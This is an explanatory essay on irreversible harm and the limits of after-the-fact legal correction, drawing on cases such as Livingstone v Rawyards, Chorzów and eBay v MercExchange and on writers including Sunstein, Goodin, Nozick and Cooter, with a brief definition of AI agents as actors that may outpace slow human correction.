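# Irreversible harm and the limits of after-the-fact correction

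## What damages, fines and court orders are meant to do

Legal systems respond to most wrongs after they happen. A court awards damages, a regulator imposes a fine, or a judge orders the wrongdoer to stop and put things right. After-the-fact correction means any response that a court or agency imposes once harm has occurred. Licences, inspections and design standards, by contrast, apply before anyone has done anything wrong. Officials cannot vet every act in advance, and most acts turn out harmless, so it is usually much cheaper to wait and respond to the harmful ones. Waiting saves money only if the later response is good enough, and what counts as good enough depends on what the response is for.

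### Who pays, who obeys and what changes

Compensatory damages are money that the wrongdoer pays the victim, in an amount based on the victim's loss. The wrongdoer pays a fine to the state, and its size usually depends on the gravity of the breach or a fixed schedule. An injunction is a court order to do something or not to do it, and anyone who disobeys risks fines or prison for contempt of court. A remedial order requires the wrongdoer to undo what it did, for instance by cleaning up an oil spill or returning goods. Courts often issue remedial orders as injunctions.

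| Remedy | Who pays or obeys | Who benefits | What it can physically change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | The wrongdoer or its insurer pays | The victim who claimed | Nothing directly; the victim can buy repairs, care or a substitute |
| Fine | The wrongdoer pays | The public purse, and people whom the threat of a fine protects later | Nothing for the present victim |
| Injunction | The wrongdoer obeys | The party who asked for it, sometimes the wider public | It can halt a harm that is still going on, or head off a repeat |
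| Remedial order | The wrongdoer obeys, at its own cost | The victim, or everyone who uses the damaged thing | It can return, repair or clean up whatever still exists |

Some remedies straddle the rows. Punitive damages, which some countries allow, go to the victim although the court sets them with punishment in mind.

Unlike damages and fines, a court order can directly require someone to stop or undo a harm, but only if there is still something to protect or restore. A judge can order a dealer to return a stolen painting, for example, if the painting still exists. Judges in the English tradition have nonetheless treated money as the normal remedy and orders as the exception, because the old common-law courts awarded money while separate courts of equity issued orders. American courts still require irreparable injury, meaning harm that money paid later would not adequately remedy, before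 they grant an injunction. A court can also issue an interim order to preserve a situation until it decides the case.

### The ideal of full restoration

The classic British statement of what damages should achieve comes from *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Company* (1880), a dispute over a small amount of coal. James Livingstone owned about an acre and a half near Airdrie, in Scotland, with miners' cottages on the surface. The Rawyards Coal Company leased the coal under all the surrounding land and dug out the coal under his plot as well. Everyone concerned, including Livingstone, mistakenly believed the company had the right to it. The House of Lords had to decide how much the company owed him in damages.

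Courts still quote Lord Blackburn's rule from *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co* that damages should be the sum that will put the injured party, as nearly as possible, "in the same position as he would have been in" without the wrong. The court therefore has to work out what would have happened without the wrong. Livingstone's acre and a half was too small for him to mine at a profit, so he could realistically only have sold the coal to the neighbouring company. His own witness put the proper price at £171 7s 6d. He received that, plus £200 for the cottages that the digging had cracked. The first judge had started from the coal's market value less the cost of working it, a measure better suited to a mine owner.

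Lord Blackburn added the qualification that a court should deny a deliberate wrongdoer many of the allowances it would make for an honest trespasser. The amount of damages can therefore depend on the defendant's state of mind as well as the claimant's loss, which fits poorly with the idea that damages are purely about repair.

International law has a parallel rule, and it too comes from an industrial quarrel. In July 1922 Poland took over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, in which two German companies had interests. A treaty between the two countries prohibited the seizure. The Permanent Court of International Justice, in *The Factory At Chorzow (Claim for Indemnity) (The Merits)* (1928), held that a state in the wrong must do what it can to "wipe-out all the consequences of the illegal act" and bring about the state of affairs that would probably have existed without it. The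 court then gave an order of preference:

1. The wrongdoer returns the thing itself, which lawyers call restitution in kind.
2. If that is impossible, it pays what the thing would be worth if it could return it.
3. In either case it also pays damages for any remaining loss.

Applying this required more conjecture than valuing the coal had. The court distrusted the parties' figures because a factory built by the state under wartime pressure might have cost more than it was worth, and the 1919 sale price was set during an economic and monetary crisis. So the judges asked experts what the business was worth on the day of the seizure and what profit or loss it would have made since. They also asked what it would be worth in 1928 if the companies had kept it, either much as it was or developed in line with their comparable plant at Piesteritz. The court conceded that the last question was hypothetical,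 but thought the comparison with Piesteritz made it much less so.

The victim did not get the property back in either of these founding cases. The coal company had already disposed of the coal, and both governments accepted that returning the factory was impracticable. Although the rules aim to restore the victim's position, the judges awarded money, or in Poland's case the promise of it. Money is often an adequate substitute. The factory, for example, was a commercial asset that its owners wanted for the returns. But the Lord Chancellor in the House of Lords noted that Livingstone might have needed the coal left in place to support some special use of the surface, a benefit "for which no money would compensate him". The facts raised no such need, so the court set the possibility aside.

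In *XX v Whittington Hospital NHS Trust* (2020), the UK Supreme Court upheld damages for surrogacy for a woman who lost the ability to bear children after a hospital repeatedly misread her cervical tests. Lady Hale, for the majority, repeated that damages aim to put the claimant back where she would have been without the error, and accepted that when doctors cannot cure an injury, damages must compensate as far as money can. Paying for surrogacy comes closer to restoration than a payment for distress would, because it may give the claimant the family she wanted, but it does not restore her ability to carry a child herself.

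The same limit appears at a much larger scale in the 2025 advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice, the successor to the court that decided Chorzów. In Verfassungsblog's *A Panoply of Consequences?* (2025), Maria Antonia Tigre and colleagues read the opinion as keeping the full-reparation rule while treating restitution as often unfeasible for widespread, long-term environmental damage. Restitution can include rebuilding damaged infrastructure and restoring ecosystems, according to *Climate justice*, a JusticeInfo summary of the opinion. Where nobody can calculate the loss precisely, the court allows compensation based on fairness and aggregate estimates. This helps claimants who cannot prove the exact amount of their loss, but the money does not bring back a submerged coastline.

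### Restoring a loss and deterring the next one

Restoration means returning the victim or the situation to how it was before the harm, or how it would have been without it. Deterrence means preventing future harm by making people expect to pay for it. One award of damages may do both, which is probably why people confuse them. But whether an award restores depends on what the victim ends up with, while whether it deters depends on what potential wrongdoers expect before they act, including how likely they think they are to get caught.

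An ordinary consumer case shows restoration working about as well as it ever does. Suppose that a broadband company adds a $30 fee, which its contracts do not allow, to the bills of 10,000 customers. Two years later a regulator makes it refund everyone with 5% simple interest. Each customer gets back

$30 × (1 + 0.05 × 2) = $33,

and the company pays out $330,000 in all. The customers lost money and they get money, in an amount that the billing records show exactly. The company is solvent and knows whom to pay. For nearly all of them $30 changed nothing else in the meantime, and the interest covers the delay. Had the refund taken four years, $36 would have done the job equally well. A purist could object that nobody paid the customers for the time they spent complaining, but the correction has otherwise succeeded.

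The same refund is a weak deterrent. The company has in effect borrowed $300,000 from its customers at 5%. If a bank would have charged 8%, also as simple interest, the loan would have cost $48,000 in interest. The company paid its customers $30,000, so it is $18,000 ahead even after being caught and repaying everything. If regulators catch only half of such fees, a company that does the calculation expects to repay an average of $165,000 for every $300,000 it takes. With 5% as the value of time, it would have to pay $660,000 when caught to cancel the expected gain, which means a fine of $330,000 on top of the refund. The fine would add nothing to what the customers get. Its only value would be in deterring this company, or a rival that reads about the case, from charging such fees in the future.

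The Chorzów judges reasoned that if Poland owed only the factory's value when it took possession, plus interest, a lawful purchase and an unlawful seizure would be "indistinguishable in so far as their financial results are concerned". They objected that this would be unjust and contrary to the treaty's purpose. They did not argue from deterrence, but a government that pays the same either way has little financial reason to respect the prohibition on seizure.

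A penalty can also deter without restoring anything. A heavy fine on a factory that has poisoned a lake may persuade every similar factory to install filters, while the lake stays dead. Court orders fit less neatly into this distinction between deterrence and restoration. The climate opinion, as Verfassungsblog describes it, treats the duties to stop wrongful conduct and to guarantee that it will not recur as separate from reparation for past damage. Like deterrence, these duties concern future conduct, but they require a change directly, whereas deterrence relies on the fear of having to pay.

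### The time a correction takes

Correction lag is the time from the start of a harm until a correction takes effect. It has four stages:

- **Detection:** somebody notices that harm is occurring.
- **Attribution:** somebody establishes who or what caused it.
- **Decision:** a court or agency settles whether the conduct was wrongful and what should follow.
- **Execution:** the wrongdoer pays or complies, or officials enforce the order.

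The stages can overlap, and their lengths vary greatly from case to case. At Chorzów the first two took almost no time because a government had openly taken over a factory, but the decision took years. The court found the seizure unlawful in May 1926 and laid down the principles of compensation in September 1928, more than six years after the takeover. By then it had still not fixed a sum, and none had been paid.

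In the hospital case, the most damaging delay came before anyone discovered the errors. The hospital misread a smear test in 2008, and nobody noticed until 2013. Proper treatment in 2008 would have carried a 95% chance of a complete cure. By June 2013 the cancer was too advanced for the surgery that would have preserved the claimant's ability to bear a child. Judgment on liability followed in May 2016, a judge assessed the damages in September 2017, and the UK Supreme Court settled the dispute over surrogacy in April 2020. Those seven years were no doubt hard on the claimant, but a court that ruled within a week of the discovery would have faced the same medical facts.

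People carry out most of this work, and they need time to notice harm, investigate, hear arguments and enforce decisions. The party causing the harm may not have the same limits. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or other body in which AI agents make and carry out most of the operating decisions, even if humans own it or sit on its board.

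### The same overcharge with one fact changed

The broadband refund worked despite a two-year delay. Suppose it took nine months to detect the problem, three to trace the fee to a change in the company's pricing, ten to get a ruling and two to credit the accounts. Now suppose one of the 10,000 customers was a small café with no cash to spare.

With some bad luck, a $30 fee can close a business through a series of ordinary events. The fee leaves the café's account a few dollars short on the day its insurance premium is due. The bank rejects the payment and the insurer cancels the policy. The café's lease requires insurance, so the landlord, who has a better tenant waiting, ends the lease. The café closes in the third month, six months before anyone notices the fee.

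At the end of the second year the owner receives $33, like everyone else. The refund reverses the overcharge but does not compensate her for the closure. A larger award could cover part of the difference. Under the Chorzów approach she would claim the value of the business and the profits it would have made since, which might come to tens of thousands of dollars. She would first have to prove that the fee closed the café, while the company would point to her thin reserves and the landlord's opportunism. She would also have to show what the café would have earned in the two years it was closed, probably without a comparison as useful as the Piesteritz plant.

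If she proves all of it and the company pays in full, she will have the café's value in money. But another tenant has the premises, and her regulars are used to going elsewhere. She can open a new café, perhaps a better one, but no order against the broadband company will reopen the old one on its old terms. Her two employees are worse off. They lost wages when the café closed, and the refund scheme doesn't cover them because they were never the company's customers.

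## What makes a harm irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in the strict sense that time runs in one direction, so the word needs a narrower meaning to be useful. The broadband customers got their $30 back with interest, but they had still gone two years with $30 less, and in that strict sense their loss is as permanent as the closure of the café. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) makes the same point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* with the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never have that afternoon again.

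According to Sunstein, whether an act seems irreversible depends on how narrowly people describe it. If a government builds a highway in May, the chance to use that land for anything else that month is gone for good. But the government can dig up the highway later, so anyone who cares more about the land than about its use in May will call the decision reversible, though expensive to reverse.

Money makes it harder to define irreversible harm, because people accept payment for losses they can never undo. They sell the houses they grew up in and take dangerous jobs for higher wages. Some critics find it hard to imagine a price for an irreversible loss, but Sunstein replies that people do name such prices, at least for the risk of one. If a large enough payment always makes up for a loss, hardly any loss is irreversible in a way that matters, and courts could safely rely on damages alone.

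### Losing an option and losing something unique

Sunstein argues that people who call environmental damage irreversible usually mean either that it takes away a valuable option or that it destroys something unique.

The idea about options comes from economics. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials who must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing how much each use is worth. If they preserve the forest, they can still log it later if timber turns out to be more valuable, but if they log it, they cannot restore it if recreation turns out to be more valuable. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher later set out three conditions for it. The costs and benefits must be uncertain,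 time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. If the officials will never learn anything more about the forest, for example, they gain nothing by keeping the decision open.

On this view, companies make irreversible decisions all the time. A firm cannot recover what it spends on advertising, and its office computers resell for much less than they cost. Measures to cut greenhouse gases also have unrecoverable costs, so uncertainty can be a reason to delay them as well as a reason to hurry. Sunstein thinks the likely damage from climate change justifies the spending, but he reaches that conclusion by comparing the losses on both sides, because the irreversibility of one loss would not settle the question.

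The idea about uniqueness comes from environmental ethics. Someone who mourns the loss of a species of tiger values tigers in a different way from money, and nothing she could buy would be the same kind of good. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable, but adds that this does not make them infinitely valuable, since people spend limited sums on protecting wildlife and limited time on their friends. He argues that people who treat a species, a beach or a friendship as equal to some amount of cash misunderstand what they are giving up.

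A failed advertising campaign destroys an option but nothing unique. But suppose a town floods a valley containing a one-of-a-kind ruin after archaeologists have learned everything they ever will about it. The town loses something unique but little option value, since it had nothing left to find out. Sunstein thinks that option value suits climate change best and uniqueness suits extinction best. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applies both ideas to public health, with examples including the overuse of antibiotics.

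Option value is a reason for a decision-maker to give up something extra to avoid the irreversible choice. Uniqueness doesn't provide that guidance, and it is also harder to check because it depends on how people value a thing.

### Grading reversal by cost, time and completeness

Neither idea gives a test for whether a particular harm is reversible. Sunstein suggests that there is no sharp line between reversible and irreversible harms, and that people should ask how much reversing an effect would cost, rather than whether it can be reversed. Even lost forests can be restored with enough money. But speed and completeness also matter, since a cheap repair may take centuries or leave most of the damage in place.

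A graded definition needs three quantities. Let R(c, t) be the largest share of a harm that anyone can undo by spending at most c, within a time t of starting work. The harm is reversible for a given purpose if

R(c\*, t\*) ≥ r\*,

where c\* is the highest acceptable cost, t\* is the deadline and r\* is the share that somebody has to undo. If no repair meets all three limits, the harm is irreversible for that purpose. Irreversible harm, in words, is harm whose effects nobody can undo at an acceptable cost, or in time to matter.

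Suppose a factory contaminates a village well. A year of pumping and treatment would remove 90% of the contamination for $20,000, or 99% for $200,000. No method would remove more than half within a month. The water is safe to drink once 95% of the contamination is gone.

- If the villagers have another supply for the year and someone will spend $200,000, the harm is reversible.
- If the only body willing to pay has a budget of $100,000, it is irreversible in practice, although engineers know exactly what to do.
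- If the villagers have no other water and must drink from the well within a month, it is irreversible at any price.

The definition does not specify its limits. How much cost is acceptable depends on what the repair is worth, and people will disagree about that. A limit on completeness is even harder to set. Percentages work for contaminants or dollars, but nobody can say what percentage of a ruined reputation an apology restores, so the most precise description possible is "fully", "mostly" or "hardly at all".

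The limits do help with Sunstein's puzzle about time. It is more sensible to count only the effects that somebody has reason to care about, because R would never reach 100% for anything if the harm included the mere passage of time. A broadband customer cares about the $30 and the interest but has no particular reason to care that she was slightly poorer one March, while a prisoner has plenty of reason to care about having spent that month in a cell.

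### Severe, irreplaceable and incompensable harms

An irreversible harm can be minor, though people often use "irreversible" to stress that something is very bad. Sunstein's example is the loss of a wisdom tooth. The tooth does not grow back, but the other teeth can do the chewing, and a modest payment would cover the inconvenience if a dentist pulled it by mistake.

Severity is how bad a harm is if nobody corrects it. If a thief drains $40 million from a pension fund, the harm is severe, because thousands of people stand to lose their pensions. But if the bank returns the whole sum the next morning, it has reversed the theft. The replacement dollars are worth as much to the fund as the stolen ones, and a day's interest covers the remaining loss.

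Irreplaceability is a property of things, not events. The philosopher Erich Hatala Matthes calls an object irreplaceable if every possible substitute "would fail to be valuable in the same way as the original", a definition that Madock (2021) adopts in *The Irreplaceability of Place*. A Rubens painting meets this definition, while an umbrella normally doesn't. But if someone steals the Rubens on Monday and the police return it undamaged on Tuesday, the museum has suffered a reversible and fairly small harm, most of which could be covered by refunding Monday's visitors.

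A loss is incompensable if no sum of money would leave a reasonable person as well off as before, but it can still be easy to reverse. Suppose a clerk wrongly strikes a voter off the electoral register a month before an election. The voter could reasonably refuse any price for her vote. *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions* (Boudreaux, 2025) cites a 1984 ruling by a Rhode Island court that no amount of damages could rectify a diluted vote. Yet the clerk can put her name back in five minutes, and the new entry is as good as the old one. The harm is also not severe by most standards, though the voter may disagree, because one missing name will rarely change a result.

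### Replacing the means or changing the ends

In *Theories of compensation* (1991), the political philosopher Robert Goodin describes compensation as a way of righting what would otherwise be wrongful injuries. He argues that some policies are impermissible even if the people they harm are compensated. In an earlier version, from 1989, he distinguished two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives the victim equivalent means to pursue the same ends as before. Ends-displacing compensation helps her pursue different ends, so that she feels as well off overall as if she had never suffered the loss.

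If a driver wrecks a carpenter's van, a new van gives him back the means to go on working as a carpenter. If he also loses the use of his hands in the crash, no payment will let him do the same work. The driver's insurer can pay for travel, a comfortable house or a degree in history, and with luck he will come to enjoy his new life as much as the old one. Goodin thinks this form of compensation is inferior, because the victim has to change what he wants to fit what others can offer, but he thinks it is the only form available for irreplaceable goods.

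Whether a replacement will do depends on what the lost thing was for. Page and Heyward (2017), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, distinguish the means to an end from its constituents, which are parts of the end itself. Their example is a 2005 petition in which Inuit groups complained about the effects of climate change, including the decline of the caribou they hunt. As a means to nourishment, caribou could be replaced by food from a shop. But the petition also presented the hunt, with its skills and knowledge, as part of a distinctive culture that the groups wanted to preserve, and shop food cannot replace that. Page and Heyward conclude that losing a constituent is worse than losing a means, other things being equal, because it always damages the end, while losing a means does so only if no other means is available.

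One proposed way to tell whether people hold land sacred or only use it is to listen to how they talk about it. Someone who regards threatened land as a sacred burial site can explain how it became sacred and tell the stories attached to it, while someone who only uses the land will describe its useful features. This test seems sensible, but claimants who expect more money for sacred land have an incentive to learn such stories even if they don't hold the land sacred.

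Madock argues that both kinds of compensation fail for a lost homeland, using the example of small island states such as Tuvalu and Kiribati, which rising seas may make uninhabitable. Other philosophers have proposed giving the islanders a right to relocate, a passport that lets them settle in a country of their choice, or territory from a polluting state on which to rebuild their own. Madock objects that these proposals treat a homeland only as a means to safety, rights and self-government. They ignore its connection to the islanders' past and their attachment to that particular place, which even a perfect replica would not satisfy. Ends-displacing compensation also fails, in his view, and offering money might insult the islanders by implying that their homeland was worth its market price. He concludes that some irreplaceable goods cannot be compensated for at all.

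This conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. Madock cites Goodin's figure that 8% of residents in an area proposed for a third London airport said they would not move at any price. But they were talking about houses, not a homeland, and they gave up nothing by saying no in a survey. New territory would also restore a great deal, including the islanders' ability to govern themselves. Madock himself accepts that displaced people need somewhere to live, and wants apologies and truth commissions in addition to compensation. He also accepts that some people feel no connection to their homeland, or even dislike it. These points are compatible with a more modest claim, that for most islanders no amount of money or land would restore everything they had reason to value.

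### The legal test of irreparable injury

Judges face a version of this problem when they choose between awarding money and ordering someone to stop. The leading American case is *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange owned a patent on a method of running an electronic market and tried to license it to eBay, but the companies could not agree. A jury found that eBay had infringed the patent and that MercExchange should get damages. MercExchange also asked for a permanent injunction, which the trial judge refused, largely because the company was willing to license its patents and did not use them commercially. An appeals court reversed that decision, holding that a patent owner who proves infringement should get an injunction in all but exceptional cases.

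The Supreme Court rejected both approaches as too categorical and sent the case back without saying who should win. It held that a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show that:

1. it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. legal remedies such as damages are inadequate to compensate for that injury;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

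The judges agreed on the test but not on how often money would be enough. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by two colleagues, noted that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases since at least the early nineteenth century. He found this unsurprising because it is hard to protect a right to exclude others by making them pay while they keep using the invention. Justice Kennedy, joined by three colleagues, pointed to firms that hold patents mainly to collect licence fees. Such firms can use the threat of an injunction to demand exorbitant fees, and damages may well be enough to compensate them. In Page and Heyward's terms, a patent is only a means for these firms, so money is a good replacement for it.

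In 1990, the legal scholar Douglas Laycock pronounced the irreparable injury rule dead in the *Harvard Law Review*. As Boudreaux recounts, Laycock surveyed hundreds of twentieth-century cases and found the rule "wildly wrong as a description of what courts actually do". Judges kept repeating it but routinely granted injunctions in fields such as civil rights and the environment. When they refused one on the ground that damages were adequate, Laycock found that they had some other reason. Boudreaux sees the same habit in a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court declined to stop the Navy dropping ordnance off Puerto Rico without a permit. The majority cited judges' traditional discretion over injunctions, but he suspects that it really did not want to disrupt training during the Cold War. Laycock's argument is about what explains decisions, and it leaves open whether judges ought to care if an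 injury is irreparable.

Boudreaux thinks *eBay* revived the irreparable injury rule in a worse form. For permanent injunctions, "irreparable" used to mean that money could not repair the injury, which makes the first two factors of the *eBay* test the same requirement. For preliminary injunctions, which are interim orders, it means that the harm would happen before the final judgment and that the judgment could not repair it. Neither meaning fits a separate first factor in a test for permanent injunctions. The test also oddly requires a plaintiff to show an injury it "has suffered", although an injunction mostly helps with injuries still to come.

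Boudreaux argues that some judges in environmental cases have read "irreparable" as "significant". In 2010 a federal appeals court declined to stop Maine from permitting leg-hold traps that unlawfully caught endangered Canada lynx, because the trapped lynx usually recovered. In 2019 a court in Washington halted gillnet fishing that threatened North Atlantic right whales. Boudreaux attributes the difference to the judges' unexamined views about which animal mattered. The decisions could also reflect a difference in reversibility, since a lynx that heals is roughly back where it was, while the death of a whale from an endangered population can't be undone. But this doesn't explain every case he lists. In 2021 a court refused to stop an oil pipeline largely because a big spill was unlikely. That may be a good reason to refuse, but it concerns the probability of a spill, not whether anyone could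 reverse one.

Boudreaux would prefer courts to enforce environmental statutes as written, or at least to presume that an ongoing violation warrants an injunction unless a compelling national interest weighs against it. Courts could then mostly stop arguing about what "irreparable" means. But an injunction can itself cause irreversible harm. In Sunstein's example, an order against using a logging road could prevent foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests.

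The economist J. Gregory Sidak challenges the idea of irreparable injury in *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?* (2011), a lecture about business disputes. He notes that courts typically call harm irreparable when it is hard to put a figure on it. In 2006, for example, the software company z4 argued that no one could calculate how successful it might have been if Microsoft had not infringed its patent. Sidak finds such claims hard to believe now that economists have better data and methods. Courts also do not demand exact figures. They already estimate patent damages by imagining a voluntary negotiation, in which the royalty falls between the least the owner would accept and the most the infringer would pay.

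Sidak grants some exceptions. In a few cases the obstacles to measurement may be real. A wrongdoer may also owe more than it owns, although Sidak thinks bankruptcy law and corporate takeovers offer other ways to deal with that. The exception he takes most seriously is harm that destroys value instead of transferring it. When an infringer takes a patent owner's sales, one company loses profits and another gains them. But if owners cannot keep infringers out, they may invest less in new products. Consumers then lose products that nobody develops, and whose value is difficult to estimate with any confidence.

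For companies that mainly want profits, Sidak is probably right that courts call too many harms irreparable. His answer to insolvency is weaker, because a company that causes $500 million of damage and has $50 million of assets can pay its victims at most ten cents on the dollar in bankruptcy. Measuring a loss also doesn't reverse it, so the closed café would stay closed even if a court valued it exactly.

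### Six cases

The table applies the graded definition to six cases and splits the database in two, since everything there depends on the backup.

| Harm | Best available repair | Time it takes | What stays undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cash | Pay the same amount, with interest | Days, once somebody pays | Usually nothing |
| Felled old-growth tree | Plant a seedling | Centuries | The original tree, and its benefits in the meantime |
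| Leaked secret | Delete the copies and forbid further use | Hours, if few people have it | Whatever people have already learned |
| Year of wrongful imprisonment | Release the prisoner, clear the record and pay lost wages | Days to years | The year |
| Deleted database with a backup | Restore the copy | Minutes to days | Entries made since the last backup |
| Deleted database without a backup | Rebuild it from other records | Months or more | Anything nobody recorded elsewhere |
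| Extinct species | None known | No date in sight | The species |

Stolen cash is the easiest harm to reverse because any other cash can replace it, but someone must have the money to do so. If the thief has spent the cash and owns nothing, a court judgment against him does not restore the victim's money. An insurer can still reimburse the victim, but the insurer then bears the loss.

Felling an old tree shows why cost alone is a poor measure of reversibility. A seedling costs a few dollars, but it may take eight hundred years to grow as large as the tree it replaced, so nobody now alive will see that happen. How much this matters depends on what people wanted from the tree. A sawmill can buy other timber, and a homeowner who wanted shade can put up an awning, but someone who valued that particular tree for its age and history cannot replace it. Felling it also removes the option to decide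 later, as Arrow and Fisher described, since an owner who leaves the tree standing can still cut it down next year.

A leak can be reversed while few people know the secret. If an employee emails a formula to one rival, who deletes it unread, the owner has lost almost nothing. Once the formula is public, no court order can make people forget it. Sidak describes a Californian trade-secret case in which the owner won a billion-dollar verdict and settled for damages, a stake in the company that had taken the secret and the removal of its chief executive. That may well have satisfied the owner, because a business wants the profits from a secret. For a patient whose medical records leak, a similar settlement would be a poor substitute for privacy. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, includes privacy among the fields where irreversibility helps to explain what lawyers call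 irreparable harm. He also notes that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough. Leaks raise the same problem, because the patient cannot be sure who kept a copy.

A man who spends a year in prison cannot have that time again, but neither can a man who spends an afternoon playing tennis, so strict reversibility does not distinguish the two cases. The difference is in what they lost. The tennis player chose his afternoon and will have others much like it, whereas the prisoner may have missed a parent's last months or a child's first words, which he cannot experience in any later year. Parts of the harm are still reversible. The state can release him and clear his record, and payment for lost wages gives him the means to do what he would have done with them. Anything it pays for the year itself is at best ends-displacing compensation, which helps him pursue other ends in place of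 the ones he lost.

Whether a harm is irreversible depends on the circumstances as well as the act, as the database example shows. The same command can cause an hour's inconvenience on one system and a permanent loss on an identical one, depending on whether somebody made a backup beforehand. Madock says that he would not regret losing his computer and getting a new one, provided his work was backed up. Without a backup, the outcome depends on whether the data can be recreated. A shop can rebuild its customer list from invoices and emails at some expense, but a research station cannot recreate forty years of rainfall measurements if it loses its only record of them.

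Extinction is irreversible on every measure in the table. Better technology might one day change that, but perhaps not completely. Goodin argued, in a passage Sunstein cites, that an artificial watercourse is no adequate substitute for a wild river, because people value the river partly for its origins and history. Someone who agrees would presumably say the same about an animal bred in a laboratory to resemble an extinct one.

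In 1978 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether to let a federal agency finish a dam in Tennessee. The dam was expected to wipe out the only known population of the snail darter, a small fish protected by the Endangered Species Act. As Boudreaux describes the decision, Chief Justice Burger declined to weigh the fish against the dam because Congress had already given endangered species priority, and the court stopped the work. If the fish had died out before the case reached the court, even an order to demolish the dam could not have brought it back.

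## Deaths: damages can deter them but cannot undo them

When a wrongdoer kills someone, a court can only award money, and the person who lost the most cannot receive it. English and American judges once concluded from this that if a victim died before winning her case, her claim died with her, and her relatives had no claim of their own. A careless driver could therefore owe far less for killing a pedestrian than for breaking her leg.

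### Whom the money is for

In *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses* (2003), the legal economist Robert Cooter describes two kinds of statute that American states passed to replace the old rule. Wrongful-death statutes let relatives and dependants claim for their own losses. Survival statutes, which only some states have, let them also claim for the victim's losses between injury and death, including any pain she suffered.

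The family's financial loss is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose a woman who died at 40 had earned $60,000 a year, spent $15,000 of it on herself and would have worked for another 25 years. Her family has lost $45,000 × 25 = $1,125,000, before adjustments for pay rises and for receiving the money early. The same calculation gives almost nothing for a retired man or a small child, however much their families miss them.

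States differ on what else relatives can claim. When Cooter wrote, Kansas allowed claims for grief, lost companionship and lost parental guidance, but capped damages for them at $250,000. In Los Angeles, the recommended jury instructions were to consider whether the dead person was "kindly, affectionate or otherwise" and to ignore the heirs' sorrow. New York jurors had to put an economic value on the dead person, even a child who had never earned anything. Massachusetts jurors had to use their common sense to find a sum that would compensate the family fully. Cooter compares this to a homeless person asking a friend to use common sense to find his house, because no such sum exists.

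In most states, nobody can claim damages for the years of life the victim lost. If a retired man with no dependants dies instantly in an accident, the wrongdoer may owe little more than the cost of the funeral.

### Why people cannot simply pay for the harms they want to do

A driver who kills someone by accident often pays the family, through an insurer, and drives again. A society could in theory treat every harm like this, and let people do whatever they liked on condition that they paid for it afterwards. Lawyers usually discuss why societies don't in terms that come from Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. They start from entitlements, meaning interests that the state has decided to favour over competing ones, and ask how the state protects them:

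- Under a **property rule**, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price the holder accepts, so she can refuse to sell.
- Under a **liability rule**, someone can take or destroy it without her consent if he pays a value that a court or agency sets.
- Under an **inalienability rule**, she cannot sell it even if she wants to.

The same thing can fall under different rules in different situations. Calabresi and Melamed use the example of a house owned by a man called Taney. A neighbour who wants it has to persuade Taney to sell, but the government can take it for a road if it pays the official value. If Taney is drunk, he cannot make a binding sale.

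The law protects a person's life with a similar mixture of rules. Nobody may buy a life, even with the person's consent, and a murderer goes to prison however much he offers the family. But drivers and bus companies impose small risks of death on other people and can't negotiate a price in advance with every pedestrian who might step into the road, so courts mostly apply a liability rule to accidents. Criminal punishment helps stop offenders from turning other protections into liability rules. If a thief only had to pay the market price when caught, the owner's right to refuse a sale would be worth very little. The Chorzów judges said something similar about a seizure that costs no more than a purchase.

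In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks why a society should not permit every harm as long as the victim is fully compensated. One of his answers is that this would give all the gains from an exchange to the person who takes. Suppose Ann would sell her watch for $500 and Ben would pay up to $800 for it. If they bargain, they will settle somewhere in between and share the $300 gain. If Ben may take the watch and then compensate Ann for her loss, she gets $500 and is no better off than before, while he keeps the whole $300.

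Nozick's other main answer is that people would dread having an arm broken even if they knew the attacker would compensate them in full. If society permitted assault as long as the attacker paid compensation, many people who were never attacked would spend their lives afraid, and nobody would owe them anything, because no particular attacker caused their fear. The payments to victims would therefore fall short of the total harm. This is a good reason to prohibit assault, but a weaker reason to prohibit harms that nobody sees coming, such as a slow poison a company secretly adds to its products.

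A simpler point in the same chapter matters more for deaths. If nobody can compensate for an injury, permitting it only with compensation amounts to forbidding it. But Nozick recognizes that this would seem to forbid anything that might kill someone, including driving and mining. Every society accepts some risk of death and needs a way to decide how much, and on what terms.

### Cooter's formula

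Cooter proposes to set the terms by looking at how reasonable people deal with small risks. He begins with ordinary injuries and a tool from economics, the indifference curve. This is a line on a graph that joins all the combinations of health and wealth that someone finds equally good. If an accident reduces her health from h₀ to h₁, the right damages are the extra wealth that puts her back on the same curve:

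u(h₀, w₀) = u(h₁, w₁), so damages = w₁ − w₀.

Here u is how well off she considers herself, w₀ is her wealth before the accident and w₁ is the wealth she would need after it. Someone with a broken wrist might honestly say that $8,000 would make her as well off as she was before the accident.

The curve ends at a certain level of health, below which she cannot say how much money would make up for the loss. In some cases she has never thought about it. Most people, for example, have no view on whether they would rather lose their sight or their hearing, but could choose if they had to. In other cases no amount of thought would produce an answer. Most parents cannot name a sum that would leave them indifferent between having their child and having the money, and many would think it wrong to try. Cooter therefore counts the death of a child as an incompensable loss.

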